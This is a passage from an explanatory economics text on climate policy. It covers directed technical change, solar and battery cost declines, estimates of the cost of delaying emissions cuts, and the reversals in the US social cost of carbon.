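With *ε* at 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately at either rate of time preference. Acemoglu and colleagues stress this agreement because Nordhaus and Stern had reached different conclusions. But the loss from not following this policy is twelve times as large at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. In the last column, the best policy leaves research with dirty technology for about fifty years, so a ten-year delay causes almost no loss. Temperatures then rise for about 300 years and come fairly close to the disaster level.

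### What critics found when they ran the model

Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011) programmed the model themselves and published a comment under the same title. With *ε* at 10, they found that an initial carbon tax of only $10 a tonne was enough, but that growth fell from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent in the first decade and stayed low for forty years. Acemoglu and colleagues had promised little or no loss of *long-run* growth, which is compatible with a forty-year slowdown, though voters living through it might still object.

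Hourcade and colleagues' most important objection concerns *ε*. They calculated that a 10 percent rise in the price of dirty energy would reduce its use by about 15 percent if *ε* is 3 and by 24 percent if *ε* is 10. In studies of petrol, the reduction was only 3 to 6 percent. They concluded that the true *ε* is below 1. If *ε* is 0.5, the carbon tax starts at $350 a tonne and reaches $1,000 within thirty years, and controlling the climate requires an end to long-run growth.

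An *ε* that low would make clean research about six times as profitable as dirty research, so researchers should have switched long ago without any subsidy. Hourcade and colleagues themselves asked why, in that case, most research had stayed in the dirty sector. The petrol studies also cover years when drivers could hardly buy a practical electric car. How easily people can replace fossil fuels depends partly on what engineers have already invented. Early research can therefore make fossil fuels easier to replace, a benefit that a model with a constant *ε* leaves out.

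The model's treatment of carbon dioxide is harder to defend. In the model, warming falls from 1.5°C to zero in eighty years, whereas much of the carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere stays there for centuries. When Hourcade and colleagues corrected this, the carbon tax never ended, even when clean and dirty inputs were strong substitutes. They also objected that the model fixes the number of researchers, so a government can move them between sectors but cannot train or hire more. Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne (2014), in *Modelling the redirection of technical change*, added that more realistic assumptions make the model's results even more pessimistic.

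The percentages in the delay table are therefore poor estimates of what delay would cost in practice. But the claim that prices and past progress steer research does not depend on those percentages, and economists have tested it directly.

### Evidence from cars and air conditioners

Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of air conditioners by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins. Manufacturers innovated to make the machines cheaper when energy prices were stable, and to make them more efficient after oil prices rose in the 1970s. David Popp found that energy prices had a similar effect on American patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994.

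Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied patents for car engines in 80 countries. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and the internal combustion engine as dirty. Their sample included more than 3,000 patent holders, and their main analysis covered 1986 to 2005.

Carmakers face different mixes of fuel prices because they sell in different countries. Aghion and colleagues estimated each firm's mix from where it had sought patents before 1986, so that later inventions could not affect the estimate. Firms facing 10 percent higher fuel prices later filed about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones.

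They also found path dependence, meaning that past choices make similar choices more likely later. Firms tended to work on clean engines if they had done so before or were surrounded by clean inventors, and the same was true of dirty engines. In their simulations, the stock of clean inventions overtook the dirty stock in about fifteen years when fuel prices were about 40 percent above the 2005 level. At lower prices it took longer, because the existing lead in combustion engines kept attracting research.

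This is good evidence that policy can change what firms invent, but weaker evidence that it cuts emissions, since a patent may never lead to a car that anyone buys. The study also ends before electric cars had a mass market, and it covers one industry with a few large firms that plan years ahead.

### The fall in solar and battery prices

Solar modules cost about $100 a watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019, after adjusting for inflation. In 2024 Chinese factories sold them for around 10 cents, though a glut had pushed some prices below cost. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025.

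Economists often describe such declines with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total past production doubles. Creti, Kotelnikova and colleagues (2017) cite rates of 25 percent for solar panels, 13 percent for fuel cells and 11 percent for wind power between 1975 and 2000. Ten doublings reduce the cost by 94 percent at a learning rate of 25 percent, and by 69 percent at a rate of 11 percent.

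Government programmes created much of the early demand for solar panels. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, far more than coal power cost. Chinese companies built large factories to supply this market, with help from local governments, and from 2013 China was also the biggest buyer. None of these governments could have known how far prices would fall.

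Batteries, by contrast, first improved largely through consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells for portable devices in 1991, and sales of phones and laptops paid for much of the early progress, though subsidies for electric cars became important later. Governments that ignored batteries in the 1990s still got better ones, which supports the case for waiting. This happened partly because people wanted light batteries for reasons unrelated to the climate, which is rarely true of clean cement or steel.

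Most economic models underestimated the fall in solar costs. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections for the decade from 2010. On average, modellers expected the cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6 percent a year, and none expected more than 6 percent. It actually fell by about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, that amounts to a fall of about 80 percent, compared with the 23 percent implied by the average projection.

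Way and colleagues then projected future costs from each technology's record. They found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save the world trillions of dollars compared with keeping the existing energy system, even without counting climate damage, because faster deployment brings prices down sooner. If that is right, early action pays for itself and the dispute over discount rates matters much less. But the projected saving depends on production causing prices to fall.

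### Separating learning from time

In *The Perils of the Learning Model* (2014), Nordhaus doubted that anyone could tell how much of a technology's falling price is due to growing production. He argued that estimates of learning rates include progress that would have happened anyway. If production doubles every two years and the price falls by 20 percent with each doubling, the record looks the same as if the price had fallen by 10.6 percent a year regardless of production. Falling prices also increase production, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

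The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to buy early. In an invented example, the world has installed 1 gigawatt of a technology that costs $5 a watt and will compete with fossil fuels once its price falls to $1 a watt.

| Learning rate | Total installed before the cost reaches $1 a watt | Total subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 148 gigawatts | $64 billion |
| 10% | about 40,000 gigawatts | $7.1 trillion |

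Halving the learning rate makes the subsidy about 110 times as large. If the rest of the observed decline in cost would happen over time regardless of purchases, a government that has overestimated the learning rate would do better to buy slowly.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) tested whether production lowers costs by studying American weapons production during the Second World War. The military ordered aircraft and ships because it needed them, so low prices did not cause the growth in production. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to progress that came with time. Nobody knows whether the same split applies to solar panels, but it suggests that production does lower costs, though by less than raw learning rates imply.

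"Learning" is also a misleading name for some of the fall in solar costs. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) broke down the decline in module costs from 1980 to 2012 and found that public and private research contributed most over the whole period. Larger factories became much more important after 2001, while practice on the production line mattered less. Market subsidies still helped, because companies with growing sales could justify more research and bigger factories. But to get these gains, a country needs a market large enough to support such factories, which a handful of demonstration projects would not provide.

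Solar panels are also a favourable example to pick with hindsight. They are small, identical and made by the million, so manufacturers can try an improvement within months. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that nuclear reactors became more expensive as France built more of them. Early subsidies for technologies like reactors may produce very little progress.

### Why cheaper technology can still favour later cuts

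Even if policy makes clean technology cheaper, governments may not need to cut emissions sooner. In *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, Goulder and Mathai (1998; journal version 2000) compared two ways knowledge accumulates.

If knowledge comes from research, a planner who expects research to lower the cost of cutting emissions in twenty years should leave some cuts until then. Knowledge can also come from the cuts themselves, through learning by doing. In that case, a tonne avoided today also makes later cuts cheaper, which favours early action. But expecting cheaper cuts later is still a reason to postpone some of the work, and Goulder and Mathai could not say in general which effect is larger.

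They also found that the best carbon tax is lower when policy improves technology, because each extra tonne will be easier for future governments to deal with. In their numerical results, the effect on the timing of cuts was very weak either way. Schwoon and Tol report in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change* that the best path in detailed energy-system models with learning by doing has instead involved much larger early cuts, unlike in their own model with inertia.

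These results conflict less with Acemoglu and colleagues than they seem to. Goulder and Mathai's argument for postponing cuts depends on someone doing research in the meantime to make clean technology cheaper. A government that takes the argument as a reason to do nothing will not have that technology when it has to make the cuts.

Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl (2007), in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy*, attribute part of the remaining difference to the policies a government can use. If it can subsidise research without limit, the carbon tax only has to deal with emissions. If it can't, perhaps because it doesn't know which laboratories to fund, a high early tax has to encourage research as well. They found that in this second case, the argument for early action in learning-by-doing models also applies to research. The second case is probably closer to reality, since governments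 are seldom good at choosing laboratories.

### Buying options or cutting emissions

Germany's early solar subsidies were an expensive way to cut emissions. If a kilowatt-hour of solar power at 50 cents replaced coal power that cost 3 cents and emitted a kilogram of carbon dioxide, avoiding a tonne cost €470, many times the carbon price that either Nordhaus or Stern recommended. Germany could have avoided far more emissions by spending the money on insulation or on replacing coal with gas. But the subsidies also helped make solar power cheap for the rest of the world, and for that purpose they were probably a bargain, even if they caused only part of the later fall in prices.

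Creti and colleagues give the standard rule for early purchases of clean technology, which counts the value of learning as well as avoided emissions. If a clean product costs $100 more per tonne avoided and the right carbon price is $60, buying it is still worthwhile if it lowers the cost of later purchases by at least $40 in total. Expensive early purchases therefore make the most sense for young technologies that could eventually replace a lot of fossil fuel, and little sense for mature technologies or those whose costs have not fallen as production grew.

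A single country has less incentive to follow this rule than the world as a whole does. German households paid for the panels, but buyers everywhere got the lower prices. Clean technology gets cheaper for a small country without any effort on its part, as long as larger countries keep paying for it. If every government relies on others to pay, progress slows for all of them.

The evidence thus supports early spending on research and young technologies more strongly than it supports expensive emission cuts made only for their immediate effect. It doesn't support postponing all cuts. Goulder's *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy* reviewed models with conflicting results on timing and found that, in all of them, some immediate abatement was needed to get technical change going. It also found that the cheapest policy combined support for technology with measures to reduce emissions,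 and that costs fell most when governments announced their climate policy in advance.

A new option also does nothing for the climate until people use it. Fossil fuel emissions reached a record in 2025, even though solar panels and batteries were cheaper than almost anyone had predicted, because the world had added clean energy faster than it had retired fossil energy. Governments that had invested only in new options would still have to persuade the owners of working coal plants to close them.

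## What delay was predicted to cost, and what it has cost

The cost of a ten-year delay depends on what governments do when it ends. They can keep the original temperature limit and cut emissions faster, which makes the cuts more expensive. They can also accept a higher limit, which avoids that expense but warms the planet further. Some economists combine both effects by comparing the delayed path with the best path their model can find. Estimates differ enormously, partly because economists have measured these different things.

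### Reaching the same target later

*The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2014) reviewed what models implied about the cost of starting late while keeping the same target. The Council advises the US president, and Barack Obama's administration had just proposed limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. The White House's *New Report* (2014) presented the findings as a reason to act at once.

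The Council's economists collected 16 studies containing 106 pairs of model runs. Both runs in a pair had the same target, usually a concentration of greenhouse gases, but climate policy started later in one. The climate ends up about the same either way, so the cost of delay is the difference in abatement cost. For example, if delay raises abatement cost from 0.20 to 0.30 percent of GDP, the increase is 50 percent.

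The economists then fitted a line through these results, a method called regression, to estimate how much each decade of delay adds to the cost. Their simplest regression included only the length of the delay. Others also included how strict the target was, whether some countries started on time while others waited, and which model produced the result.

| What the regression takes into account | Rise in abatement cost per decade of delay |
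|---|---|
| Length of delay only | 37% |
| Also the target and which countries wait | 41% |
| Also differences between models | 56% |
| Targets above 600 parts per million only | 24% |

The Council of Economic Advisers chose an overall estimate of a 41 percent increase in cost for each decade of delay, which it rounded to 40. It added the increases rather than compounding them, so twenty years of delay would raise the cost by about 80 percent. Strict targets cost much more to reach late. According to the Council, Gunnar Luderer's team found in 2012 that waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million by 50 to 700 percent, depending on the model. If the industrialised countries started on time and only the others waited, the increase was between zero and about 200 percent.

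Many of these models search for the cheapest path, so a ban on early abatement can never lower the total cost, because paths that delay abatement are also available without the ban. These models can therefore estimate how much delay costs, but they can't test whether it costs anything. The policies that started on time also typically began with a low carbon price that rose steadily. The 40 percent figure is therefore evidence for starting such a policy promptly, but it provides little evidence about whether the first carbon price should be high.

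A 40 percent increase also matters less if the original cost is small. In *Economic mitigation challenges* (2013), Luderer, Pietzcker and colleagues ran 285 scenarios with different start dates, carbon prices and available technologies. If worldwide emissions cuts began after 2015 and every technology was available, an even chance of staying below 2°C cost about 1 percent of world output over the century, and a two-thirds chance cost 1.4 percent. Raising those costs by 40 percent would add 0.4 to 0.6 percent of output.

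Costs averaged over a century don't show when people pay them. A government may survive a cost of 1 percent of output spread over decades but lose office if the same total falls within one term. Luderer and Pietzcker's team also measured how much climate policy would slow consumption growth in its worst decade. They found that fifteen more years of delay raised the lowest achievable temperature limit by up to 0.4°C, chiefly because the transition became so abrupt. The Potsdam Institute's *Delaying climate policy would triple short-term mitigation costs* gives the effect on the early years in its title. In *Implications of Weak Near-term Climate Policies on Long-term Mitigation Pathways*, Luderer, Bertram and colleagues (2013) found that weak policy until 2030 would leave owners with more fossil fuel equipment to scrap, and doubted that the late transition was politically feasible.

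### Models that cannot reach the target

After a long delay, some models have no path that reaches a strict target, because the modellers have limited how fast energy systems can change or which technologies exist, and no allowed combination cuts emissions quickly enough. These failures distort average costs, because a failed model produces no estimate to include. In an invented example, three models estimate the cost of the same target as a share of output.

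| Model | Cost if cuts start now | Cost after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 1% | 1.2% |
| Intermediate | 2% | 3% |
| Inflexible | 3% | No solution |
| Average of the reported costs | 2% | 2.1% |

Delay raised the cost by 20 percent in one model and 50 percent in another, and made the target unreachable in the third. The average cost seems to rise by only 5 percent because the third model, which was inflexible and had the highest cost without delay, dropped out of the average. Reviews of ambitious targets have the same problem even without delay, since only the more optimistic models produce a cost figure for those targets.

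The Council avoided most of this problem by comparing each model with itself, which would give 35 percent in the example, but the inflexible model would still be missing. The Council's main regression used only 58 of its 106 pairs. It left out pairs in which the model failed, the cost rose by more than 400 percent, or the delay was longer than 30 years. When the economists counted failures as very large increases instead of dropping them, the estimated cost per decade went up.

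Whether a model can still reach a target after a delay often depends on one technology. Several models include power stations that burn plants and store the resulting carbon dioxide underground, which removes carbon from the air. In a comparison of ten models that the Council reviewed, two of the three with this technology could still reach the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide after a delay, and none of the seven without it could. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2014 similarly reported that many models could not reach about 450 by 2100 after considerable delay, or without key technologies. The delay costs in the successful runs therefore assume far more carbon removal than exists today.

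Modellers set the limits that make a run fail, using their own judgement, so a failed run does not prove that a target is physically impossible. Most modellers underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Model comparisons have also concentrated on factors that raise abatement costs, such as delay and missing technologies, and few of the models allow climate policy to correct existing waste and so partly pay for itself. Politics may be a tighter constraint than engineering. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (2024) found that the most ambitious paths still had about an even chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C, but that the chance fell to between 5 and 45 percent after allowing for feasibility limits, especially the capacity of governments to carry out such a programme.

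### Letting the target slip

Governments can also respond to delay by accepting more warming. Using Nordhaus's damage estimates, the Council calculated that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost an extra 0.9 percent of world output every year. In 2014, 0.9 percent of US output was about $150 billion. Going from 3°C to 4°C would cost a further 1.2 percent of world output every year.

At today's emissions and the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne, a ten-year delay adds about 0.2°C, and a delay of about fifty years adds a whole degree. The Council's two damage figures roughly fit a curve in which the percentage of output lost is 0.18 times the square of the warming in °C. On that curve, going from 2°C to 2.2°C costs only an extra 0.15 percent of output a year. The equation in Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 model gives 0.29 percent.

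Both figures are below the 0.4 to 0.6 percent it would cost to catch up after a ten-year delay. By this rough comparison, a government that has already lost ten years should accept the extra 0.2°C rather than try to return to the original limit. But Bilal and Känzig's estimate of 12 percent of output per degree puts the damage from 0.2°C at 2.4 percent a year, so catching up would be well worth its cost. The choice between the two responses depends far more on the damage estimate than on whether delay raises abatement costs by 37 or 56 percent a decade.

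Smooth damage curves also leave out thresholds. In the Council's example, crossing some temperature sets off severe and irreversible harm. If the threshold were known to be 3°C, the world could stop just below it. If it is equally likely to be above or below 3°C, stopping there carries about a 50 percent risk of having already crossed it. The Council reported that Cai, Judd and Lontzek added several uncertain thresholds to DICE, each costing 5 or 10 percent of output once crossed, and this more than doubled the best carbon price. Lemoine and Traeger found a 45 percent increase in similar work. An extra 0.2°C of warming could therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on whether it crosses a threshold.

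### The loss compared with the best policy

In a 2012 article for The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus wrote that waiting fifty years to begin cutting emissions would cost $4.1 trillion, which he considered a large sum. He got this figure by adjusting the $2.3 trillion estimate in his 2008 book to the economy and prices of 2012.

David Friedman, an economist who favours waiting, drew the opposite conclusion from the number. Spread over the rest of the century, it came to about $48 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of 1 percent of world output. He then noticed that Nordhaus seemed to have added up costs over 250 years, which reduced the share to a fiftieth of 1 percent.

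Friedman's conversion makes the loss look smaller than it is. The $4.1 trillion is a present value, so Nordhaus had already discounted the later losses. Friedman states in a footnote that dividing it by the number of years is correct only if the economy grows at the discount rate. With Nordhaus's discount rate of 5.5 percent and growth of 2 percent, 250 years of output have a present value of about 29 times this year's output. The loss is then about 0.17 percent of output a year, which is eight times Friedman's lower figure but still small.

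*The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, by Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman, Theo Moers and Gernot Wagner, gives a very different answer. In their main case, a ten-year delay is as bad as losing about 4 percent of consumption, or $3.6 trillion, in each year of the delay. The journal PNAS has asked them to revise the paper, so the numbers may change.

Daniel and colleagues get 4 percent by assigning the whole loss to the ten years of delay, while Friedman got a twentieth of 1 percent by spreading his over a century or more. The roughly 80-fold difference partly reflects those different periods, so the totals are easier to compare.

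| | Nordhaus, 2012 | Daniel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | 50 years | 10 years |
| Total loss | $4.1 trillion | about $36 trillion |
| Loss compared with one year | about 5% of output | about 40% of consumption |
| Best carbon price at the start, per tonne of CO2 | about $10 | about $190 |

The second total leaves out discounting within the decade, and the two estimates are in dollars from different years. Even so, the newer estimate is about nine times as large for a delay one-fifth as long.

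Most of this follows from the carbon price. If the right price is $190 a tonne, each tonne the world should have avoided but emitted does $190 of damage. Daniel and colleagues describe a cut of about 30 percent as half of the best rate, so their best policy would avoid about 60 percent of emissions. With emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year, a year without policy then causes about $4.6 trillion of avoidable damage. The best policy would itself cost about 38 percent of the damage it prevents, using an abatement equation like Barrage and Nordhaus's, in which cost rises with the power 2.6 of the cut. Subtracting that cost leaves a net loss of $2.8 trillion, reasonably close to the published $3.6 trillion.

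In 2007, Nordhaus recommended a carbon price of about $10 and an emissions cut of 14 percent in 2015. His price is 19 times lower than that of Daniel and colleagues, though inflation accounts for some of the difference, and his cut is about four times smaller. Daniel and colleagues get their high price partly by treating abatement as insurance. Nordhaus's calculation gives a net loss of only $34 billion for a year without policy, because postponing a policy that does little at first costs little. The estimated cost of delay therefore depends mostly on the choice of discount rate, damage equation and attitude to risk.

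They also found that governments could avoid about two-thirds of the loss by making about half of the best cut during the delay, which takes a carbon price of $63. The abatement equation shows why. Suppose the best cut prevents 100 units of damage and costs 38, for a gain of 62. Half that cut prevents 50 units but costs only 6, because the cheapest tonnes come first, so the gain is 44, or 71 percent of the maximum. This result is more robust than the $3.6 trillion figure, because it follows from the rising cost of each further tonne and holds whether the carbon price is low or high.

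An immediate 60 percent cut would be impossible in practice because power stations and vehicles last for decades. If the world could have cut only 10 percent in the first few years, it would lose less by missing those years than the calculation suggests. But a late start would then make the later cuts more expensive.

Every estimate of this kind also compares delay with a policy that works as designed. Friedman points out in *Climate* that real policies do not. The United States turns more than a third of its maize into ethanol under rules first justified as climate policy, although later research found that this did not reduce emissions. Delaying such a policy costs nothing. Yet Friedman also writes that if people are confident that a tonne of emissions does at least $5 of damage, they should make the cuts that cost less than $5 a tonne now and wait for better information before making expensive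 ones. He seriously doubts whether warming will do net harm, but his rule, like the result from Daniel's team, favours starting with the cheapest cuts.

### Emissions since 1990

Fossil fuels and cement released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and a record 38 billion in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. Growth sped up after governments agreed to the Kyoto Protocol. The EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington, reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1970 to 2000 and then by 2.2 percent a year, largely because developing countries burned more coal. *Climate Change 2022* (Grubb, 2022) presented the IPCC's finding that average annual emissions were the highest in human history. Growth in carbon dioxide emissions has since slowed to about 0.3 percent a year.

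The 1992 climate convention asked developed countries, roughly, to hold their emissions at the 1990 level. If the whole world had held its fossil emissions at that level, it would have emitted about 270 billion tonnes less by 2025, assuming the actual rise was steady. That reduction is nearly twice the budget left for 1.5°C at the start of 2027 and corresponds to about 0.12°C of warming.

The cost of that 0.12°C depends on which estimate of climate damage is right. Barrage and Nordhaus's equation puts it at about 0.1 percent of world output a year at today's temperature, while Bilal and Känzig's estimate implies 1.4 percent. Thirty-five years of data on emissions and temperature have not resolved this more than tenfold difference.

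Some researchers have instead estimated the damage from all past emissions. *The historical social cost of fossil and industrial CO2 emissions* estimates how much each country reduced global wealth through its emissions from 1950 to 2018. The United States and China account for the largest shares. *Historical carbon emissions will generate greater economic costs in the future*, published by Science Media Centre Spain, covers a study that found most of the economic harm from past emissions is still to come. One of the experts consulted for the article warned against treating the figures as definitive. Such totals are much larger than the cost of delay, because a world that had started cutting emissions early would still have burned fossil fuels for decades.

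### What an earlier start would have cost

A modeller can start DICE in 1970, forbid abatement until a chosen year, and then look for the cheapest way to stay within a temperature limit. Simulations with the 2013 version typically give these results.

| | Start in 1980 | Start in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions per decade for 2°C | 6% rise until 2020 | 30% fall until 2040 |
| Time until abatement costs 3% of world output, for 2°C | 50 years | 5 years |
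| Highest yearly cost for 2°C | 13% of output | 16% of output |
| Highest yearly cost for 1.5°C | 18% of output | 25% of output |

On the cheapest path from 1980, emissions would still have grown for the first forty years, but by 6 percent a decade instead of the actual 24 percent. The advocates of a slow start were right that an early policy could be gentle, but it had to begin early to stay gentle.

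The total discounted cost of staying below 2°C rose by only 10 to 20 percent over the forty years of delay, because the money saved in the meantime offset much of the higher cost later. The cost of staying below 1.5°C doubled, rising by 40 percent between 2010 and 2020 alone. By 2020, each further year of delay added about $0.6 trillion to the cost of the 2°C limit and $5 trillion to the cost of the 1.5°C limit.

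If the modeller sets no temperature limit and uses DICE to balance abatement against damage, a late start hardly changes the typical path. Most of the cost of delay is then extra climate damage, worth about $0.6 trillion for each year of waiting around 2020, with a range of $0.1 to $1.6 trillion. Delay mainly reduces the chance of a cool outcome. The best path stayed below 2°C in 18 percent of the simulations with a 1980 start and 5 percent with a 2020 start.

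The costs in the table are far higher than Luderer and Pietzcker's 1 percent of output, even allowing for the difference between a peak and an average. This version of DICE may overestimate how much carbon the world must remove to hold the temperature steady, so the comparison between start dates is more useful than the totals.

In 1997, Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade considered almost exactly this delay. They estimated that waiting until 2020 to start would raise the cost of staying below 450 parts per million, very roughly a 2°C limit, by 25 to 72 percent. DICE gives a smaller increase of 10 to 20 percent for a longer delay, probably because their model includes the added cost of a faster transition and DICE does not.

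### The world nobody can observe

All of these estimates depend on models of a world that acted early. Economists can measure what people emitted and what solar panels cost, but they have to model what would have happened after a worldwide carbon price in 1990. The models may overstate or understate the cost of delay. In the DICE simulations, clean technology gets cheaper at a fixed rate whatever governments do, so an early start brings no extra progress, which makes delay look too cheap. The simulations also give planners in 1980 perfect knowledge of future costs and a temperature limit that governments adopted only decades later. This makes delay look too costly, because real governments would have made expensive mistakes, as some did with ethanol.

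Waiting did bring some of the benefits its advocates promised. Solar panels and batteries cost a small fraction of what they did in 1990, so a government can now avoid many tonnes of emissions for much less than it would have cost then. People are also richer. Cheaper clean energy and roughly flat coal use in the decade after 2013 have made the highest emission scenarios much less plausible, so continued delay would probably do less damage than older projections implied.

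But waiting only partly explains why technology got cheaper, since early subsidies in a few countries helped bring down the price of solar panels. A country that did nothing in those years gained by waiting, but the whole world could not have, because some countries had to pay for the subsidies.

The closest the world has come to following a plan is Wigley, Richels and Edmonds's late path to 550 parts per million. On that path, emissions rose for forty years to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year, then began to fall. In 2026, total emissions are close to 12 billion tonnes. If 550 parts per million were still the goal, the delay might have cost about as little as they expected. But at the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, that concentration would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, and governments have since promised to keep warming well below 2°C.

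## Reversals in the US social cost of carbon

Daniel and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay assumes that governments keep a climate policy once they adopt it. The United States has repeatedly changed even the damage estimate it used to justify its policies. Since 2010, federal agencies have put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, then $1 to $8, then $51, and then $190. Since May 2025, they have had instructions not to put a dollar figure on it.

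### How the number enters a federal rule

To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists run an integrated assessment model twice. The second run contains one more tonne of carbon dioxide, emitted in a chosen year, and is otherwise identical. They then discount the extra damage in each later year back to the year of the emission and add it up:

social cost of carbon = sum over all years of (extra damage in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

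where *t* counts years from the emission and *r* is the discount rate. Nordhaus's recommended price comes from the path with the highest welfare. The US government instead measures damage on the path it expects the world to follow, so it doesn't have to decide how much warming to accept. For its first estimates, it ran DICE, PAGE and a third model called FUND many times and averaged the results.

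An agency writing a rule multiplies the change in emissions by the social cost of carbon and counts the result as a benefit or a cost, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) explains. Suppose an efficiency standard costs manufacturers $600 million a year, saves buyers $200 million in electricity and avoids 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its benefits exceed its costs if avoiding a tonne is worth more than $40. At $51 a tonne, the standard has a net benefit of $110 million a year, and at $8, a net cost of $320 million.

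The social cost of carbon affects companies only through the rules that agencies use it to justify. Nobody pays it the way they would pay a carbon tax.

### From a court ruling to no number

The federal government began using these estimates because it lost a lawsuit. In November 2007 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected fuel economy standards that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had set without putting a money value on carbon emissions. The judges held in a revised opinion, *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), that this omission was arbitrary. Agencies then began to include their own estimates, and in 2009 Barack Obama's administration set up an interagency working group so that they would all use the same ones.

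| Year | Event | Value per tonne of CO2 | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Court requires agencies to value carbon | none set | none set | not specified |
| 2010 | First interagency estimates | $50 for 2030 emissions (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Global |
| 2013, 2016 | Updates | nearly half as much again | unchanged | Global |
| 2017–2020 | First Trump administration | $8 or $1 (2016 dollars) | 3% or 7% | US only |
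| 2021 | Biden's interim estimates | $51 for 2020 emissions (2020 dollars) | 3% | Global |
| 2023 | New EPA estimates | $190 for 2020 emissions (2020 dollars) | 2% | Global |
| January 2025 | Trump withdraws the interagency estimates | none | 3% and 7% if a law requires a figure | US only, where the law allows |
| May 2025 | White House guidance | none | none | US only, where the law allows |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates air pollution. The values are for emissions in different years because a tonne emitted later does more damage. For 2030 emissions and a 2.5 percent discount rate, the 2010 estimate is about $61 in 2020 dollars, while Joe Biden's interim estimate was $89. His administration only adjusted the older figures for inflation, so the increase beyond inflation came from the 2013 and 2016 updates.

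In September 2023 Biden told agencies to use the estimates in budgets, purchasing and environmental reviews as well, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Trump withdrew the estimates in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### What caused the two largest swings

The first Trump administration kept similar models but counted only damage inside the United States and used a discount rate of 7 percent alongside the usual 3 percent. The $51 estimate is about $47 in 2016 dollars, which allows a rough comparison. The figure for global damage at 7 percent is inferred from the other three.

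| | Global damage | US damage only |
|---|---|---|
| 3% discount rate | $47 | $8 |
| 7% discount rate | about $6 | $1 |

The fall from about $50 to $8 therefore came entirely from leaving out damage in other countries, and the further fall to $1 came from the higher discount rate. The number of dollars attributed to each change depends on which is applied first. Narrowing the scope first removes $39, and raising the discount rate then removes $7. Raising the rate first removes $41, and narrowing the scope then removes $5. The narrower scope divided the estimate by about six, and the higher rate divided it by about eight. These ratios are approximate because the $1 is rounded and the estimates may be for slightly different emission years.

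The rise from $51 to $190 had different causes. The EPA used newer research on climate damage and a new modelling framework, following advice from the National Academies of Sciences. It also lowered its range of discount rates. At an unchanged rate of 2.5 percent, its estimate for 2030 emissions was $140, about 1.6 times the earlier $89. If the same ratio holds for 2020 emissions, the new research and models would have raised $51 to about $80. The lower discount rate would then have multiplied that by about 2.4, accounting for about two-thirds of the rise in proportional terms.

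A one-point change in the discount rate matters more when the rate is already low, because damage in distant centuries then carries more weight. The EPA's estimate for carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 rises from $140 to $380 a ton when the rate falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percent.

In 2017 the official estimate of the social cost of carbon fell by more than 80 percent because a new president made different choices about whose losses to count and how to discount them. New evidence explains none of that fall, though it explains some of the increase in 2023. The case for waiting, however, assumes that later governments will adjust policy as they learn more.

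### Whose damage to count

Those choices had a basis in White House guidance from 2003, which told agencies to focus on domestic effects and set default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Americans also bear most of the cost of US regulation. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *Proposed Repeal of GHG Standards for Fossil Fuel Fired Electricity Generating Units* that agencies must weigh domestic costs against domestic benefits. On this view, a rule that costs Americans $40 for each tonne of emissions avoided and prevents $8 of damage to them is foreign aid that Congress never approved.

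Supporters of a global figure answer that damage abroad also reaches Americans, for example through trade, so models that count only losses inside US borders understate the national interest in cutting emissions. They also argue that US cuts encourage other countries to cut. If each country counted only its own losses, all of them would emit too much.

If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $8 of damage in the United States and $47 worldwide, other countries would have to cut about five extra tonnes for every tonne the United States cuts for the global figure to serve American interests. Full reciprocity would exceed that. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so if all other countries matched its percentage cuts, they would cut about seven tonnes for each American tonne. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics doubt reciprocity would be complete,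 but even partial reciprocity supports a figure well above $8. If other countries cut only two extra tonnes for each American tonne, the figure that serves American interests would be $24.

Distrust of the models is a separate objection. In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then the acting White House official in charge of regulation, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the uncertainties were too great for any dollar figure. He listed future economic growth, technology, the right discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, though the last is far less uncertain than the rest.

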